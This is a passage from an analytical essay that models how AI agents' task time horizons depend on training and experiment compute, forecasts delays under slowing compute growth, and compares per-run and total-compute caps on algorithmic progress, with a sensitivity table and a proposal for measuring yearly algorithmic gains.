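where $g_C$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of training and experiment compute, and $\theta$ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the time horizon.

The assumption that only experiment compute limits research rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of the model that includes human staff. In that version, if staff numbers kept growing at their old rate, halving the growth of compute would slow growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

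They tested part of the theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with the same methods. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose in a roughly straight line as training compute increased by about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches 50% reliability on tasks that take a person a month in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Allowing for the flattening raises the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

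These dates already look too late. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 essay by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the agents had very precise instructions. The staff member also doubts that, by the end of the year, METR could still make tasks long enough to measure the true time horizon. This is stronger evidence against the old trend that the forecast starts from than against the link between compute and progress.

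The two kinds of cap would also have different effects in the model. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their data that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued under a per-run cap, with training runs staying the same size instead of growing fourfold a year, the time horizon would double about every 15 months, a little less than half as fast as before. Over three years it would rise five- or sixfold instead of 35-fold. This probably overstates progress, because the calculation doesn't account for the loss of experiments that the cap forbids.

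A total-compute cap would also freeze experiment compute. Algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. With $\beta$ set to 1 for illustration, they gain the same absolute amount each year, so methods that were improving threefold a year at the start would improve 4.3-fold in three years. That is close to the lowest row of the example and far below the 27-fold gain from a steady threefold rate.

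The evidence for the forecast's main assumption is its weak point. Compute, staff and spending all grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, as did time horizons, so the data can't show which of the three drove progress. A pause would make their trends diverge for the first time.

### What matters most

The last table changes one input at a time from a baseline with a threefold yearly gain, half of which survives, and a 64-fold larger run. This baseline gives an effective compute of 330.

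| Input | Range | Effective compute of the first large run |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain at fixed size | 1.6× to 10× | 130 to 2,000 |
| Growth in available compute | 2.2-fold to 64-fold | 59 to 330 |
| Share of the gain that survives, in logarithms | A quarter to three quarters | 146 to 758 |
| One method that grows as $C^{0.25}$ | Absent or present | 330 to 940 |

The row for available compute includes the whole 27-fold gain, on the assumption that it carries over to a run only 2.2 times larger than the cap. Such a small increase in scale is unlikely to make the improvements much less effective.

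The yearly gain affects the result most, changing it by a factor of about 16, because it compounds over three years. The other inputs change it by factors of about three to six. How well methods carry over matters more when they improve quickly. If methods improve tenfold a year, the surviving gain ranges from 5.6-fold, if a quarter of the progress carries over (measured on a log scale), to 178-fold, if three quarters does.

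Companies could measure the yearly gain directly before any pause. Each year, they could train a model using their current methods and the same amount of compute, without outputs from stronger models, and give it the same tests. Repeating this with a hundred times more compute would show how much of the gain carries over to larger training runs. Even at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, each year's two training runs would together use about 1% of the compute of a single 10²⁶ FLOP run.
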